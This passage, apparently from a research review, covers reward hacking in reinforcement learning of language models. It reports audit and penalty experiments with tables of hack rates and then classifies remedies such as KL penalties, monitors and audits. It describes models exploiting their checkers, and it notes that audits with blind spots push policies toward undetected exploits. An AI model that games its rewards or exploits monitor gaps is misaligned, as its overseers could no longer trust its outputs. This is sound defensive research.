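The update now pushes against the exploits exactly as hard as it would have pushed towards them. The standard deviation doesn't change, so this holds whether or not the algorithm divides by it. Giving caught exploits the failure reward $b$ would only remove the push towards them.

Li and colleagues started from a model that was already exploiting in 24 percent of its rollouts and trained it for 40 more steps. The table shows the hack rates in the last ten:

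| Passing responses audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, single responses at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| The eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
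| All | −2.5 | Near zero |

Choosing the right groups to audit did not help without a penalty below the failure reward, and that penalty was not enough when the groups were chosen at random. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks as auditing in random order, because the budget was a share of passing responses and fewer responses passed once exploits disappeared. But auditing a tenth of passing responses instead of a third was too little, and hack rates stayed at 40 and 45 percent in two runs.

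Full coverage with a reward of 0.5 is the same intervention as the penalty with a perfect monitor, which kept the hack rate near zero in the earlier experiment. The penalty was in place from the start of that experiment, when exploits were rare. In this one, the exploit was already established when the intervention began, and between 1 and 21 percent of rollouts still used it at the end. The runs also differed in length and learning rate, but it would make sense if preventing an exploit took a weaker penalty than removing an established one.

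The learning algorithm can determine whether audits have any effect. A standard way to correct for partial checking is to audit responses at random and enlarge the penalty for each caught exploit to make up for the missed ones. In the Countdown-Code environment, each caught exploit received a reward of −5.94. When GRPO was run without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, hack rates fell below 1 percent in all three runs. With the division, one run ended at 19 percent, probably because the division limits the size of an advantage and so cancels most of the enlarged penalty.

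Even without the division, models trained with random audits were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on test problems than models trained with the fewest-passes rule. Auditing everything gave about the same accuracy as that rule, so the update that random audits estimate did not cause the loss. Li and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the estimate and to which groups get the audits.

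They also found a way to predict the outcome before training. For each audit rule, they added up the advantages that exploits would receive on about 1,000 prompts at the starting model. A negative total predicts that exploitation will die out, and a positive one that it will persist. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

All these runs lasted only 40 steps on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the check used for audits was reliable. An audit with a blind spot would push the policy towards behaviour the audit misses, just as a monitor with a blind spot would.

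### Sorting the remedies

The remedies differ in whether the exploit would still win if training never stopped, and in whether they use evidence about the true reward:

| Effect | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy at which training settles, without checking responses against the true reward | KL and chi-squared penalties, entropy bonuses, SignCert-PO, gated rewards | Gating raised pass@4 from 0.220 to 0.581; SignCert-PO beat Dr. GRPO in five of six settings |
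| Keep the same optimum but delay or block the way to it | Lower learning rate, tighter clipping, early stopping, gradient regularisation | Gradient regularisation raised accuracy with a weak judge from 1.9 to 67.8 percent |
| Bring in new information about the true reward | Monitors with penalties or screening, audits | A perfect monitor or well-placed audits brought hack rates near zero |

Gated rewards use some outside knowledge, since someone or something must decide which reward comes first. New information usually changes the optimum too, because an exploit earns less once it is caught. But unlike a KL penalty, new information can distinguish an exploit from an unusually good solution.

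A training run of ordinary length may not show whether a remedy has prevented an exploit or only delayed it. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, for example, early stopping worked as well as a KL penalty. To find out, a developer can plant the exploit at a high starting frequency and continue training. If the exploit dies out, the update makes it less likely even when it is common. If it takes over, as it would under gradient regularisation in the three-response example, the remedy depended on the exploit being rare.
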